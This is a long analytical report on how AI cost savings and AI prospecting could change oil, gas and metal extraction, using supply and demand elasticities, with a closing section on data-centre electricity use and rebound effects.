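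The rule uses the saving as a share of the price, which is usually smaller than the saving as a share of the cost. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that widespread use of AI could cut costs by up to 10%, or roughly $2.50 a barrel, at a new deepwater oil field that costs about $10 a barrel to develop and $15 to operate. American crude averaged $61 a barrel in the months before the 2026 Iran War, so k would be about 4%. If every oil producer saved that much, world output would rise by about 0.7%, assuming elasticities of 1 for supply and 0.2 for demand.

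Not every producer could make these savings. The IEA points out that many older facilities lack the sensors and data links that AI needs, and fitting them costs money. If a well already earns several times what it costs to run, cheaper maintenance adds to the owner's profit but hardly changes how much oil comes out. Savings affect extraction most when a company is deciding whether a new well or mine is worth the investment.

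### How strongly producers and buyers respond to prices

Metal producers respond slowly to prices. Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2022), in *Energy Transition Metals*, used copper data going back to 1879 and shorter series for three other metals. When higher demand raised the copper price by 10%, output rose by 4.0% in the same year and by 8.6% after 20 years. For the same price rise, the 20-year increase was also 8.6% for cobalt, 14.4% for nickel and 20.1% for lithium. Much of the delay comes from opening new mines, which can take 10 to 20 years to go from discovery to production (Banque de France, 2025).

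Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Minerals*, found an average supply elasticity of about 0.5 for eight minerals at 318 mines. The response of output reached this size within a year of the price change and stayed there for the five years studied. They measured changes within each mine, so their estimate leaves out the effect of opening new ones. Their sample includes few Chinese mines.

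Buyers respond even less to price changes. Fernandez (2018), in *Price and income elasticity of demand for mineral commodities*, compared eight regions and found that demand for steel and aluminium was most sensitive to price in South America, where the elasticities were only 0.18 and 0.27. Metal is a small part of the cost of most buildings and cars, so cheaper metal does little to lower their prices. Demand for copper may be more elastic over decades because manufacturers can redesign their products, for example by using copper instead of aluminium in power cables, but some of the extra copper would then replace aluminium.

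Oil supply hardly changes in the short run when prices rise. Kilian and Patel (2026), in *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil*, looked at American shale producers, which many economists had expected to react quickly to prices. The average oil price rose by about 40% between February and March 2026, after the war closed the Strait of Hormuz. Shale output barely moved, implying a supply elasticity of 0.02. If a recent estimate of 0.62 had been right, output would have risen by 2.4 million barrels a day within a month. Kilian and Patel note that the response grows over time, because companies need time to complete wells and start pumping.

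Economists do not agree on the long-run price elasticity of oil and gas supply. Böhringer and Rivers tried values of 0.5 and 2 for energy in general. The IEA puts the elasticity of demand for transport fuels at 0.1 to 0.3, but this is based on the price at the pump, which also includes refining and taxes. A $10 fall in the price of a barrel lowers fuel prices by only 2 to 11%, depending on the region. European drivers respond more to price than Americans do, but they probably see a smaller percentage fall because their fuel taxes are high. The IEA estimates that a $10 fall would add as much carbon dioxide as 20 million of the world's more than one billion cars emit.

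The table shows what a cost saving equal to 10% of the price would do under elasticities close to these. The demand elasticity of 0.25 for metals is near the top of Fernandez's figures for steel and aluminium, and the 0.5 for gas is an assumption. Gas demand is probably more elastic than demand for motor fuel, since power companies can choose between gas and coal.

| | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Change in output | Change in price |
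|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, same year | 0.40 | 0.25 | +1.5% | −6.2% |
| Copper, after 20 years | 0.86 | 0.25 | +1.9% | −7.7% |
| Nickel, after 20 years | 1.44 | 0.25 | +2.1% | −8.5% |
| Lithium, after 20 years | 2.01 | 0.25 | +2.2% | −8.9% |
| Oil, long run | 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 | +1.4 to 1.8% | −7.1 to −9.1% |
| Gas, long run | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 | +2.5 to 4.0% | −5.0 to −8.0% |

Lithium's supply elasticity is more than twice copper's, but their predicted increases in output are almost the same because demand limits both. Uncertainty about how oil companies respond to prices therefore matters less than it might seem, at least over the long run.

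### What AI saves at wells and mines

An oil platform has tens of thousands of sensors that record temperature, pressure and flow. Predictive maintenance software learns the normal readings for a pump or compressor and warns engineers when the readings start to drift, so a crew can repair the machine before it fails and stops production. Engineers also use machine learning to model how oil and water move through a reservoir. Chevron's models combine field data with the physics of the rock, and the IEA says this approach cuts the time to build a geological model from months to hours. Companies can then compare many more places to drill.

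The Norwegian state-controlled oil company Equinor (2026) reported that AI had saved or earned it and its partners $130 million in 2025 and $330 million since 2020. Predictive maintenance on more than 700 machines accounted for $120 million of the total. Planning software saved $12 million at the Johan Sverdrup field by finding a layout that no one had considered.

These sums are small for Equinor. It produces about 2.15 million barrels of oil and gas equivalent a day, so $130 million is about 17 cents a barrel, or 0.3% of a $61 oil price. The true figure is lower because some of the money went to partners, which have their own share of the output.

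American shale companies report larger gains. According to the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG), Devon Energy cut its drilling costs by 12% in a year and its well completion costs by 15%. AI was only one of the causes, along with better well designs and fracturing two wells at once. Devon also tested software that controls gas lift, in which operators inject gas into a well to make the oil lighter and easier to raise. Output rose by 3 to 5% in the pilot. AAPG warns that Devon's results cannot be called typical, because companies have not used today's AI long enough for anyone to know what results are typical.

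In mines, driverless trucks can work for more of the day and use less fuel, and they save the drivers' wages. Sensors scan broken rock and separate ore from waste, so the mill crushes less material. Cameras on flotation tanks, where bubbles lift metal-bearing grains out of a mixture of ground ore and water, help operators recover more of the metal. The IEA describes these uses but gives no cost saving for a whole mine, so there is less evidence of savings for metals than for oil.

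Forecasts are much higher than the results so far. JPT's *Rystad Puts Benefits of Digitalization, AI in Upstream Oil and Gas* reports that Rystad Energy, a consultancy, expects AI and other digital tools to create almost $500 billion of value for oil and gas producers between 2026 and 2030, about half from lower costs and half from higher production. By 2030, companies would gain $80 billion a year more than in 2025. Spread over world oil production of roughly 100 million barrels a day, that is about $2.20 a barrel, some 13 times what Equinor reported for 2025. The figure per barrel would be lower if gas production were included.

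Rystad estimates that AI could save an average of nearly 10% on drilling wells on land in the United States and 15 to 20% on deepwater wells. It expects AI to help average operators catch up with the best ones, which are already close to the physical limits of drilling speed. If so, the effect on output could be larger than the average saving alone would imply, because less efficient operators are more likely to have wells that are only just too expensive to drill.

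But even a large saving would have a limited effect on output. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry analysis in which AI and digital tools reduce oil and gas production costs by 10 to 20%. If that meant every producer saved 20% of the oil price, output would rise by 3.3% under the rule, with elasticities of 1 and 0.2.

A company that uses AI can also expand for other reasons. Equinor said in January that AI was crucial to its plans for Norway. In June, it raised its forecast for Norwegian production in 2030 by 100,000 barrels a day and announced an extra $1 billion of oil and gas investment for 2027 (Equinor, 2026). But the Iran War had kept prices high for months by then, and high prices would have encouraged investment even without AI.

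### Wood Mackenzie's trillion barrels

Most of the oil in a field usually stays underground. Wood Mackenzie's *Every last drop* (2025) covers conventional fields outside the mainland United States. These fields originally held over 8 trillion barrels, of which companies have pumped out 15%. Current plans would raise this share, called the recovery factor, to 29%.

Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, used AI to estimate how much higher the recovery factor could be. It has data on more than 60 characteristics of over 30,000 fields, including reservoir depth, how easily oil flows through the rock, and local taxes. For each field larger than 50 million barrels, its software picked the 100 most similar fields. If every field did as well as the top quarter of its matches, the average recovery factor would rise to 34% and the world would have 470 billion more barrels of reserves. If every field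 matched the top tenth, the average would be 41% and the gain would be more than 1,000 billion barrels, slightly more than the world is likely to use between now and 2050.

The AI in this analysis only compares fields. To extract the extra oil, companies would have to drill more wells between the existing ones or inject water, gas or chemicals to push the oil towards the wells. Wood Mackenzie says these methods are already in use and the obstacle is investment. The comparison may also exaggerate how much more oil companies can recover, because two reservoirs can match on 60 measures and still differ in ways that affect recovery. Some of the best fields may owe their results to better rock. Wood Mackenzie considers it achievable for the whole industry to reach the level of the top quarter, but thinks the top tenth may be unrealistic.

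State-controlled companies operate the fields with almost two thirds of the potential extra oil. Iran, Venezuela, Iraq and Russia have the most to gain from reaching the top quarter, but sanctions or poor access to capital have held back investment in all four. Deepwater fields, where Rystad expects the largest drilling savings, hold less than 6% of the extra oil in the higher estimate. AI therefore seems likely to save the most money in places with little extra oil to recover.

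Axios' *AI could unleash a trillion more barrels of oil* reports a disagreement about what the estimate means for the climate. Holly Alpine, who campaigns against the use of AI in oil production, argued that the trillion barrels would not be possible without AI and that AI was making fossil fuels profitable again. Andrew Latham of Wood Mackenzie replied that the world has plenty of oil for many decades anyway, so the finding may not affect oil demand or emissions.

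Latham's argument goes too far if the extra barrels are cheaper than the ones companies would otherwise produce, though he is right that larger reserves alone do not make anyone burn more oil. Wood Mackenzie calculates that fields now in production will fall almost 300 billion barrels short of demand by 2050 without upgrades to current plans. Undeveloped fields contain almost 2 trillion barrels, but barely a tenth looks commercially viable. If existing fields did not improve, the price would have to rise until companies developed some of the more expensive oil or customers used less.

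A variant of the extraction rule gives a rough estimate of how much of the new oil would displace other oil. If new barrels reach the market regardless of price, the share that adds to total consumption is ed ÷ (es + ed). With a supply elasticity of 1, that share is 17% if the demand elasticity is 0.2 and 29% if it is 0.4. Of the 470 billion barrels, about 80 to 135 billion would add to total consumption, and the rest would replace oil from elsewhere. The rule is less accurate for such a large change, but it suggests that Alpine and Latham are both wrong by a fair margin.

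### What happened when shale oil became cheaper

In the late 2000s, American companies learned to produce oil from shale at a profit by drilling sideways through the rock and fracturing it with high-pressure water. This is probably the best recent example of a large fall in extraction costs, although high oil prices and cheap credit also helped the industry grow.

American crude oil production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in the mid-2020s. Kilian and Patel put shale at 9% of the world's oil production in 2023. Wood Mackenzie gives 20% for tight oil, which includes shale oil, probably because it also counts liquids from natural gas. Wood Mackenzie thinks tight oil production could be close to its plateau, and AAPG cites an American government forecast that the country's oil output will peak at around 14 million barrels a day and then fall by more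 than 2.5 million by 2050.

The shale boom raised world oil consumption by much less than it raised shale output. Lutz Kilian estimated that the boom had lowered the world oil price by about $10 a barrel, or roughly 8%, by mid-2014. With a demand elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, the lower price would have raised world consumption by about 0.8 to 1.5 million barrels a day. Shale producers were pumping about 4 million barrels a day by then, so some 60 to 80% of their oil replaced oil that other producers would have sold.

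The price then fell by more than half within months. Kilian found no evidence that shale was a major cause of that fall. In November 2014 OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, decided not to support the price by cutting output, and many shale companies went bankrupt over the next two years. The survivors cut costs and expanded again. From 2017, OPEC and several other countries, including Russia, limited production to keep prices up, which let American companies sell more.

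Cheaper extraction of one fuel can reduce extraction of another, as happened with shale gas and coal in the United States. American gas production roughly doubled between 2005 and 2023, and for much of that time the price was less than half its 2008 level. Power companies switched from coal to gas, and coal production fell by about half between 2008 and 2023, though wind and solar power also contributed to the fall. An estimate for gas alone would therefore exaggerate the rise in total fuel use.

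### Cartels and falling ore grades

The extraction rule applies when companies compete and each produces as much as it profitably can. Large oil exporters do not always do this. Saudi Arabia can produce oil for far less than the market price, but it holds some back to support that price. If AI made Saudi oil even cheaper to produce, the country would earn more on each barrel but have no obvious reason to sell more.

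If costs fall for producers outside the cartel, its members have to choose between cutting their own output and accepting a lower price. *Managing the Oil Market Under Misinformation* (2024), a study from the Saudi energy research centre KAPSARC, cites estimates that put the monthly elasticities of oil supply and demand at no more than about 0.05. At that level, an unexpected surplus of 1% would lower the price by 10%. (More recent studies find larger elasticities and so smaller price changes.) A cartel therefore has reason to make small cuts quickly. As long as it does, AI savings outside the cartel may change who produces oil more than how much the world produces. But the members could also stop defending the price, as they did in 2014, and then output would rise by more than the rule predicts.

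Falling ore grades raise the cost of mining metals, which can offset the savings from AI. The grade is the share of metal in the ore, and the average copper mine now digs ore with a grade of about 0.5%. Ignoring losses, a mine has to process about 167 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper at a grade of 0.6%, and 200 tonnes at 0.5%. If costs are proportional to the amount of ore, the mine would have to cut its cost per tonne of ore by 17% to produce copper at the same cost as before. Even if AI saved that much, the price of copper might not fall, but it would be lower than without AI, so the mine would still produce more.

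Cheaper mining can lower the average grade of mined ore by making poorer ore worth digging. Suppose AI raises copper output by 2%, and the average grade falls from 0.50% to 0.48% because mines start to use rock they would once have left. They would then process about 6% more ore. Better flotation reduces this effect by recovering more metal from each tonne. Sorting saves energy at the mill, but the mine still has to dig up the waste rock before sorting it. Ore tonnage in material accounts could therefore rise considerably more than metal production.

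Many mines produce several metals. Vertier and colleagues found that a mine's output of its secondary metals depended more on the price of its main metal than on their own prices. Much of the world's cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines, so cheaper copper mining could increase the supply of cobalt even if demand for cobalt did not rise.

### Whether cheaper fossil fuels delay their replacement

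Kunkel and colleagues argue that by lowering extraction costs, AI can raise demand for oil and gas and slow the move to cleaner energy. Car buyers consider fuel prices when choosing between petrol and electric models, as do governments when choosing between gas and wind power.

Such decisions last for decades, because a new gas power station may run for 30 years or more. The usual short-run demand elasticities don't capture this effect. Still, AI's savings on extraction seem too small to change many of these decisions. If the full $2.50 deepwater saving were passed on to drivers, petrol would be less than 2 cents a litre cheaper.

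AI also lowers the cost of alternatives to oil and gas. The IEA cites a Google DeepMind system that raised the value of a wind farm's electricity by up to 20% by predicting its output, since grid operators pay more for power they can plan around. GE Vernova, which makes wind turbines, aims to use AI to cut the logistics costs of installing them by 10%. The IEA estimates that AI could reduce operating and maintenance costs by up to 10% across all types of power station.

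Cheaper alternatives reduce the amount of fuel people want at any given price. In the extraction rule, a fall in demand of ed × k cancels the rise in output. That is 4% for a cost saving of 10% of the price and a demand elasticity of 0.4, and less than 1% in the deepwater example. A fairly small shift towards electric cars would therefore offset the extra oil output from AI's cost savings, whether or not AI caused the shift.

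It is less certain that AI will help clean energy as much as it helps fossil fuels. Kunkel and colleagues cite a study which found that the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy in 2022. This suggests that oil companies had a head start, though it doesn't measure how much costs fell in either industry.

AI may do more to prolong fossil fuel use at power stations than at oil wells. The IEA estimates that better maintenance could extend the lives of power stations by four years, delaying the closure of 170 gigawatts of coal plants and 60 gigawatts of gas plants by 2035. It would also keep 120 gigawatts of wind and 50 gigawatts of solar power running for longer. AI could also make coal and gas plants more efficient, saving about 200 million tonnes of coal a year before any rebound. The effect of keeping older coal plants open depends on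 what would have replaced them. Coal mining would increase if the replacement would have been wind or solar power, but if it would have been new coal plants, the main effect would be to save the steel and concrete needed to build them.

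## Cheaper prospecting for new deposits

If AI doubled the success rate of exploration drilling, world copper output would probably rise by about 1% or less in the long run. Exploration is a small part of the cost of producing copper, and a new deposit takes 16 years on average to become a mine. AI could have a larger effect by finding richer deposits than explorers would otherwise find.

### From survey to mine

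Geologists look for new deposits in areas whose rocks and faults resemble those around known ones. They sample the soil, measure properties such as magnetism from the air, choose a target and drill. In the early 1900s, when more ore was visible at the surface, prospectors made three quarters of all discoveries. Their share is now below 10%, according to MinEx Consulting's *Mineral Deposit Exploration* (2025). Most of the deposits that were easy to find have been found, and over the last 50 years the average thickness of rock and soil covering new copper discoveries has risen from 54 to 202 metres.

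Most holes drilled for copper find little of significance. S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) reports that 20% of copper holes in Australia have had significant results since 2021, compared with 27% in the United States and 33% in Argentina. Many holes are close to known ore, so the success rate in new ground is probably much lower.

A successful drill hole gives the company a drill intersection, a length of rock core containing metal, which shows what lies along one line through the ground. The company then drills many more holes to estimate the resource, meaning the tonnage and grade of the whole deposit. Geologists call a resource "measured" when the holes are close enough together to leave little doubt, and "indicated" or "inferred" when they are further apart. Only a feasibility study can show how much of the resource the company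 could mine at a profit. After the study, the company still needs permits, money and a construction crew.

According to S&P Global figures cited by the investment website Crux Investor, the average wait between discovery and production consists of 12.3 years of exploration and studies, 1.7 years before construction starts and 2.3 years of construction. Many deposits are never mined. Canadian Mining Journal's *Factors that affect whether a discovery turns into a mine* reports that Richard Schodde of MinEx reviewed 3,500 discoveries made between 1950 and 2013 and found that 45% had become mines. Some of the others were recent and may still become mines.

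A significant copper discovery costs about $500 million on average, including spending on failed searches, according to MinEx Consulting's *Copper Exploration and Discoveries in Australia and the World* (2026). That is about $100 per tonne of copper found, or 0.8% of the end-2025 price of $12,450 per tonne reported in S&P Global's *World Exploration Trends 2026* (2026).

### How AI ranks targets and chooses drill holes

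AI prospecting systems use whatever records exist for an area, such as magnetic surveys, soil chemistry, satellite images and old drill logs. Different people made these records over decades with different methods, so developers first have to make them consistent.

According to *QueryPlot* (2026), the usual method is to train an image-recognition model on maps of places with known deposits. The model takes a stack of map layers and scores each location. If known tungsten deposits in a region mostly lie near a certain type of granite and a magnetic anomaly, other places with both will score highly. Geologists then visit the highest-ranked areas and decide which are worth drilling.

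An AI model trained on past discoveries may be best at finding the kind of deposit that people have mostly found already. Steven Zhang of the Geological Survey of Canada points out in Canadian Mining Journal's *AI goes prospecting* that those discoveries were often richer, shallower and geologically simpler than the deposits explorers want now.

Closer to a deposit, AI can help predict what lies between existing drill holes. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data* (Veshchezerova, Barashov and colleagues, 2026) covers a copper prospect in eastern Kazakhstan with 45 drill holes, several trenches and electrical surveys. In one type of survey, a crew passes a current through the ground and measures how well the rock holds a charge. Copper often occurs in sulphide minerals, which hold a charge well. A deep learning model combined these measurements with the drilling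 results to predict copper grades across the prospect in three dimensions.

Veshchezerova and colleagues ran the model many times with slightly different internal settings. The model was fairly certain where the predictions agreed. A company can therefore drill where the predicted grade is highest, or where the predictions vary most and another hole would do most to reduce the uncertainty. The researchers intend the results for choosing holes, not for estimating a resource.

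KoBold Metals, an American exploration company, developed software with Stanford researchers that plans a whole sequence of holes. Mern, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent prospector v2.0*, describe how it works. Geologists write down several hypotheses about how a deposit formed, for example whether the area contains one sunken block of rock or two. Each hypothesis implies a different pattern of thick and thin ore. After each hole, the software updates the probability of each hypothesis with Bayes' rule:

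new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this drilling result if the hypothesis is true

Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely, and a hole at some spot would hit thick ore 60% of the time under A and 20% of the time under B. A hit raises the probability of A to 75%, and a miss lowers it to 33%. A hole at a spot where both hypotheses give a 40% chance would not help to tell A from B. The software weighs this kind of information against drilling costs and the mine's likely revenue, and it plans several holes ahead. It can also warn geologists when the results fit none of their hypotheses.

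Drilling is still the only way to confirm a prediction. Pyrite, an iron mineral with little value, also holds an electrical charge, so a strong signal could come from rock that contains no copper.

### What doubling the success rate would save

Suppose AI doubles the share of exploration holes that succeed, so companies need half as many to find a deposit. If drilling makes up half of the $500 million cost of a copper discovery, that cost falls to $375 million. If every other cost also falls by half, the total drops to $250 million.

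Exploration accounts for more of the copper price than $100 per tonne suggests, because companies spend the money years before they sell any metal. S&P Global puts the average wait between discovery and production at 17.5 years for copper. If the mine then sells its copper evenly over 20 years and investors want a return of 8% a year, the $100 spent on exploration has to earn about $750 per tonne, or 6% of the copper price.

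The table includes this financing cost. The last two columns use the extraction-cost rule from the previous section, with copper's 20-year supply elasticity of 0.86 and a demand elasticity of 0.25.

| | Cost per discovery | Saving per tonne of copper | Saving as share of price | Change in price | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate doubles, drilling is half the cost | $375 million | $190 | 1.5% | −1.2% | +0.3% |
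| Success rate doubles, all costs halve | $250 million | $380 | 3.0% | −2.3% | +0.6% |
| Prospecting is free | $0 | $750 | 6.1% | −4.7% | +1.2% |

These effects would roughly double if companies mined only half of the copper they found, since the sale of each tonne would have to cover the cost of finding two. They would also take decades to appear, because the owners of existing mines have already paid for their exploration and save nothing when it gets cheaper.

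How soon a mine opens matters about as much as the success rate. Opening copper mines four years sooner would cut financing costs by about $200 per tonne, even if explorers drilled as many failed holes as before. AI might help speed this up too, because companies have to choose where to drill hundreds of holes after a discovery as well as before it.

Explorers might instead keep spending the same amount and find more. The $3.6 billion a year that MinEx reports for copper exploration now pays for about seven significant discoveries, and would pay for 10 to 14 in the example. If 45% of the extra discoveries became mines, one to three more copper mines would open each year, mostly from the 2040s. With the same elasticities, about 23% of their copper would add to world consumption, and the rest would replace copper from other mines.

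The quality of new deposits could affect total extraction more than the cost of finding them. Mern and colleagues contrast large open-pit mines, whose ore contains about 0.5% copper, with deposits in central Africa's Copperbelt that contain over 5%. At 5%, producing a tonne of copper takes about 20 tonnes of ore, compared with 200 at 0.5%. A new high-grade mine producing 100,000 tonnes of copper a year would dig 2 million tonnes of ore. If it displaced 77,000 tonnes of copper from low-grade mines, those mines would dig about 15 million tonnes less, so total ore extraction would fall even though the world used more copper. However, such rich deposits are rare, and the ones in the Copperbelt are expensive to mine because they lie in thin layers up to 1,500 metres deep.

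### KoBold Metals and Earth AI

KoBold's best-known project is the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia. Earlier owners had already drilled there when KoBold bought into the project in 2022, so AI did not find the deposit. Mern and colleagues say their software helped work out its shape, size and grade in 2023. They could not publish the details while KoBold was still planning the mine, so they demonstrated the method on a simulated deposit and compared it with drilling on a regular grid. This makes it hard to judge how much the software contributed at Mingomba.

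By July 2026 KoBold had broken ground on a $2.3 billion mine at Mingomba, according to The Rio Times' *A Gates- and Altman-Backed Miner Breaks Ground in Zambia* (2026). S&P Global's *United States Ranks Next to Last in Development Time for New Mines* (2024) puts Zambia's average time from discovery to production at 34 years, the longest in the world. Mingomba looks fast by that standard if one counts from KoBold's arrival, but much less so if one counts from the deposit's original discovery, as the average does.

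KoBold is still searching for lithium in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its geologists use tablets connected to an AI system that also draws on colonial-era drill logs (Whitehead, 2026, *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium*).

The Australian start-up Earth AI has a stronger claim to have found new mineralisation with AI. It announced a molybdenum find in New South Wales in 2023 and a palladium find there in 2024. Earth AI had identified the palladium site, Fontenoy, as a target in 2022, and secured 80% of the project by committing A$4.5 million to its development, according to Mining Technology. The mineralised area measures about 2 by 2 kilometres. Axios' *AI helps uncover metals in Australia critical for clean energy* (2024) cautions that a discovery may not be profitable to mine. In 2025 the company named six more prospects. *Earth AI unveils six new mineral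 prospects in Australia* reports samples with up to 1.39% copper at one of them, but these were taken before any drilling, and the best sample is not a reliable guide to the average grade.

In November 2026 Earth AI announced a copper, gold and platinum system more than 3 kilometres long, and possibly as long as 8, again in New South Wales. Explorers first drilled the ground in 1969 and dismissed it as small and patchy. Roman Teslyuk, the company's founder, told Forbes Australia in *Earth AI strikes copper and gold where explorers gave up* (2026) that sceptics accept AI can find single good samples but doubt it can find a large, continuous deposit. A 3-kilometre system is a good answer to part of that objection, but its length does not show how much metal it contains. Estimating that also requires the width, depth and grade, and a mine is viable only if the ore is worth more than it costs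 to dig up.

It is harder to say whether AI does better than experienced geologists would have done with the same money. In 2023 Teslyuk said Earth AI had made one find of economic grade in eight holes. The share of Australian copper holes with significant results is higher, at 20%, but the two figures are not comparable because Earth AI drilled in new ground and a "significant" result may not be worth mining.

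Researchers usually test their models on known deposits. *MineTRACE* (2026), a system that shows geologists the evidence behind each score, used 3,420 known mineral sites. *Masked Mineral Modeling* (2025) hid the records for one mineral and measured how well a model could fill them in from the records for others. Such tests can exaggerate a model's value to explorers, because known deposits cluster where people have looked hardest and a model can score well partly by learning where those places are.

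Companies' own comparisons are also weak evidence. Fleet Space Technologies' *AI trained on ten million synthetic Earths outperforms conventional copper estimates* (2026) reports a success for the company's own system at a single project. Zhang says there are far fewer published studies of machine learning in use than of prototypes, and Mern and colleagues say that how often AI-made maps have led to discoveries is "poorly documented". A fair test would give AI and geologists the same area and drilling budget, then report every hole, including the failures.

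### Discovery, depletion and future prices

Mines use up their best ore, so the industry has to keep finding more to maintain output. In a 1978 model by the economist Robert Pindyck, extraction gets more expensive as reserves shrink, which gives companies a reason to explore, but each round of discoveries makes the next one harder. If reserves start small, exploration first adds to them and lowers the price. Later the price rises as new deposits become harder to find. Cheaper exploration would delay that rise and so increase extraction, but mostly in later decades.

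Companies spend about four times as much on copper exploration as they did 30 years ago but make half as many discoveries, according to MinEx, so each discovery costs about eight times as much. Doubling the success rate would, at best, reduce that to four times the earlier cost.

Prices of most metals have nevertheless shown no lasting upward trend. Gregor Schwerhoff and Martin Stuermer explain this with a model in which growing demand leads companies to develop better extraction technology, which turns poorer rock into reserves. Poor rock is so abundant that prices can stay level while extraction grows along with the economy. On this view, long-run growth in extraction already depends on continued invention. AI prospecting may be part of the invention needed to sustain that growth, in which case adding its effect to a forecast based on past growth would count it twice.

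Companies can find more metal without mining it sooner. MinEx Consulting's *Brownfield exploration gives copper supply breathing time* (2026) reports that the world mined 296 million tonnes of copper between 2010 and 2024. Even after this mining, known resources grew by 946 million tonnes, so companies added more than 4 tonnes for every tonne they mined. Most of the increase came from existing mines and advanced projects. At the existing mines, it generally extended the mine's life rather than raising output.

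Expected discoveries could raise extraction before the new deposits are mined. If mine owners thought AI would make copper much cheaper in the 2040s, they would have a reason to sell more now. The effect is probably small, because expanding a mine is slow and expensive, and the price changes in the worked example are too modest to justify selling sooner.

### Whether discovery is the bottleneck

The argument that discovery is the bottleneck rests on how few new deposits companies are finding. S&P Global lists no major copper discovery for 2025, and the total found since 2000 is less than in the 1990s alone. Only 21% of the world's exploration budget for all metals went to searching new ground in 2025, a record low. The discovery figures make recent years look somewhat worse than they are, because estimates of a deposit's size tend to grow as companies drill more of it.

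Yet many known deposits remain unmined. Of the 263 major copper deposits found between 1990 and 2025, 165 have yet to produce anything, and only 17 of those have reached construction or the last stage before production. If the 165 are of average size, they contain about 880 million tonnes of copper, enough for more than 40 years of mining at the recent rate. MinEx finds that poor economics or social and environmental problems have stalled half of the copper projects that have reached the study stage.

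Permits are a large part of the delay. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) names them as the main reason mines due to open from 2026 onwards are late. The Resolution copper project in Arizona, on a site that Native American tribes consider sacred, may not open until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after its discovery. Ecuador's government revoked the environmental licence of the Loma Larga gold project four months after granting it, following protests over water.

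Manalo also reports a lead time of nearly 30 years for projects that have not yet opened, five times as long as in the 1990s. This comparison exaggerates the change because the data cover only deposits found since 1990, so a mine that opened in the 1990s could not have taken more than about ten years. An earlier analysis by Manalo (2024) included older discoveries and found a smaller increase, from 12.7 years for mines opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those opened in 2020–2023. Longer exploration and studies contributed to the increase, as did the time needed to obtain finance and construction permits.

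For some metals, the shortage is in processing. Crux Investor cites International Energy Agency figures showing that heavy rare earths cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, because few plants outside China can refine them. Finding another deposit would do little to help unless someone also built a refinery.

Discovery and permitting are partly linked, since many known deposits are stalled because they are poor or in the wrong place. A rich deposit away from sacred land and scarce water would be easier to finance and permit than most of the 165. AI could help by finding such deposits, but new mines would take years to open. S&P Global expects copper shortages through much of the 2030s, and a deposit found in 2027 would start producing in about 2044 if it took the average time to develop.

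## Energy and materials used by AI computing

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, just over 1.5% of the world total, and will probably use about twice that in 2030. AI accounts for most of the growth, although the energy needed for a given AI task is falling very fast. Efficiency gains raise energy use if the price elasticity of demand for AI is greater than 1, and estimates of it fall both above and below 1.

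### Tasks, energy per task and training

AI's electricity use has two parts:

electricity = (number of tasks × average energy per task) + training and research

Training is the computing that creates a model. Running the finished model for users now takes more energy than training does, according to the IEA, though companies do not publish a full breakdown.

The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres, which contain large numbers of specialised chips, used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Electricity use by all data centres rose 17%, while world electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

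If energy per task fell to a tenth in a year while total electricity use rose by half, AI did about 15 times as much work (1.5 ÷ 0.1), assuming training's share of the electricity stayed the same. This measure weights each task by the energy it would have taken a year earlier, so generating a video counts for far more than writing a short answer. The number of tasks may have grown much less than 15-fold.

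IEA figures for one medium-sized model show how much average energy use depends on the mix of tasks. The model's chips use 0.05 watt-hours for a simple text answer and 7.6 watt-hours if the model first works through the problem in writing (called reasoning). An agent, which carries out several steps on its own, uses about 50 watt-hours when it runs on the same model with reasoning. If people at first wanted only simple answers and then gave one task in a hundred to such an agent, average energy per task would rise 11-fold, which would more than cancel a tenfold efficiency gain. Even with that gain, electricity use could grow by half if the number of tasks rose to 1.4 times its original level.

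The tenfold figure is uncertain. The IEA also reports that leading AI chips do 30 to 40% more computing per watt each year, and that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. Together these trends cut energy per task by a factor of slightly less than four each year, which would mean about six times as much work in 2025 rather than 15 times. Companies have also saved energy by handling many requests at once and sending easy questions to small models, but the size of those savings is hard to estimate.

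Ordinary chatbot questions use very little of the electricity consumed by AI-focused data centres. In the IEA's example, 10 billion questions a day, four times as many as ChatGPT received in mid-2025, would use 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each. AI-focused data centres used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, judging by the IEA's forecast that their use will more than triple to 465 TWh by 2030. Most of their electricity must therefore go to training, video, agents and business software.

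### How much of the growth is rebound

Nobody can observe how much AI people would have used without the efficiency gain, so the table shows results for several assumed amounts. On a scale where 2024 electricity use is 100, actual use in 2025 was 150. The calculations assume that the tenfold efficiency gain is correct.

| Growth in AI work without the efficiency gain | Electricity use without the gain | Rebound |
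|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 156% |
| 1.5 times | 150 | 100% |
| 3 times | 300 | 44% |
| 15 times | 1,500 | 0% |

Backfire therefore occurred only if AI work would have grown by less than half without the efficiency gain. The IEA says major providers reported that their active users tripled over the past year. If all the new users would have come anyway and used AI as much as earlier users, the rebound was 44%. But many of them pay nothing, and companies can afford to serve them free partly because each answer now costs little.

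Supply, as well as demand, limits how fast AI computing can grow. Memory chips and grid connections were scarce, so companies could hardly have tripled their chips and power supply in one year, whatever their customers wanted. When companies run all the chips they can get, an efficiency gain lets those chips do more work but saves almost no electricity, so the short-run rebound is close to 100%. Over several years, efficiency can change how many chips companies order, and the rebound depends more on how buyers respond to price.

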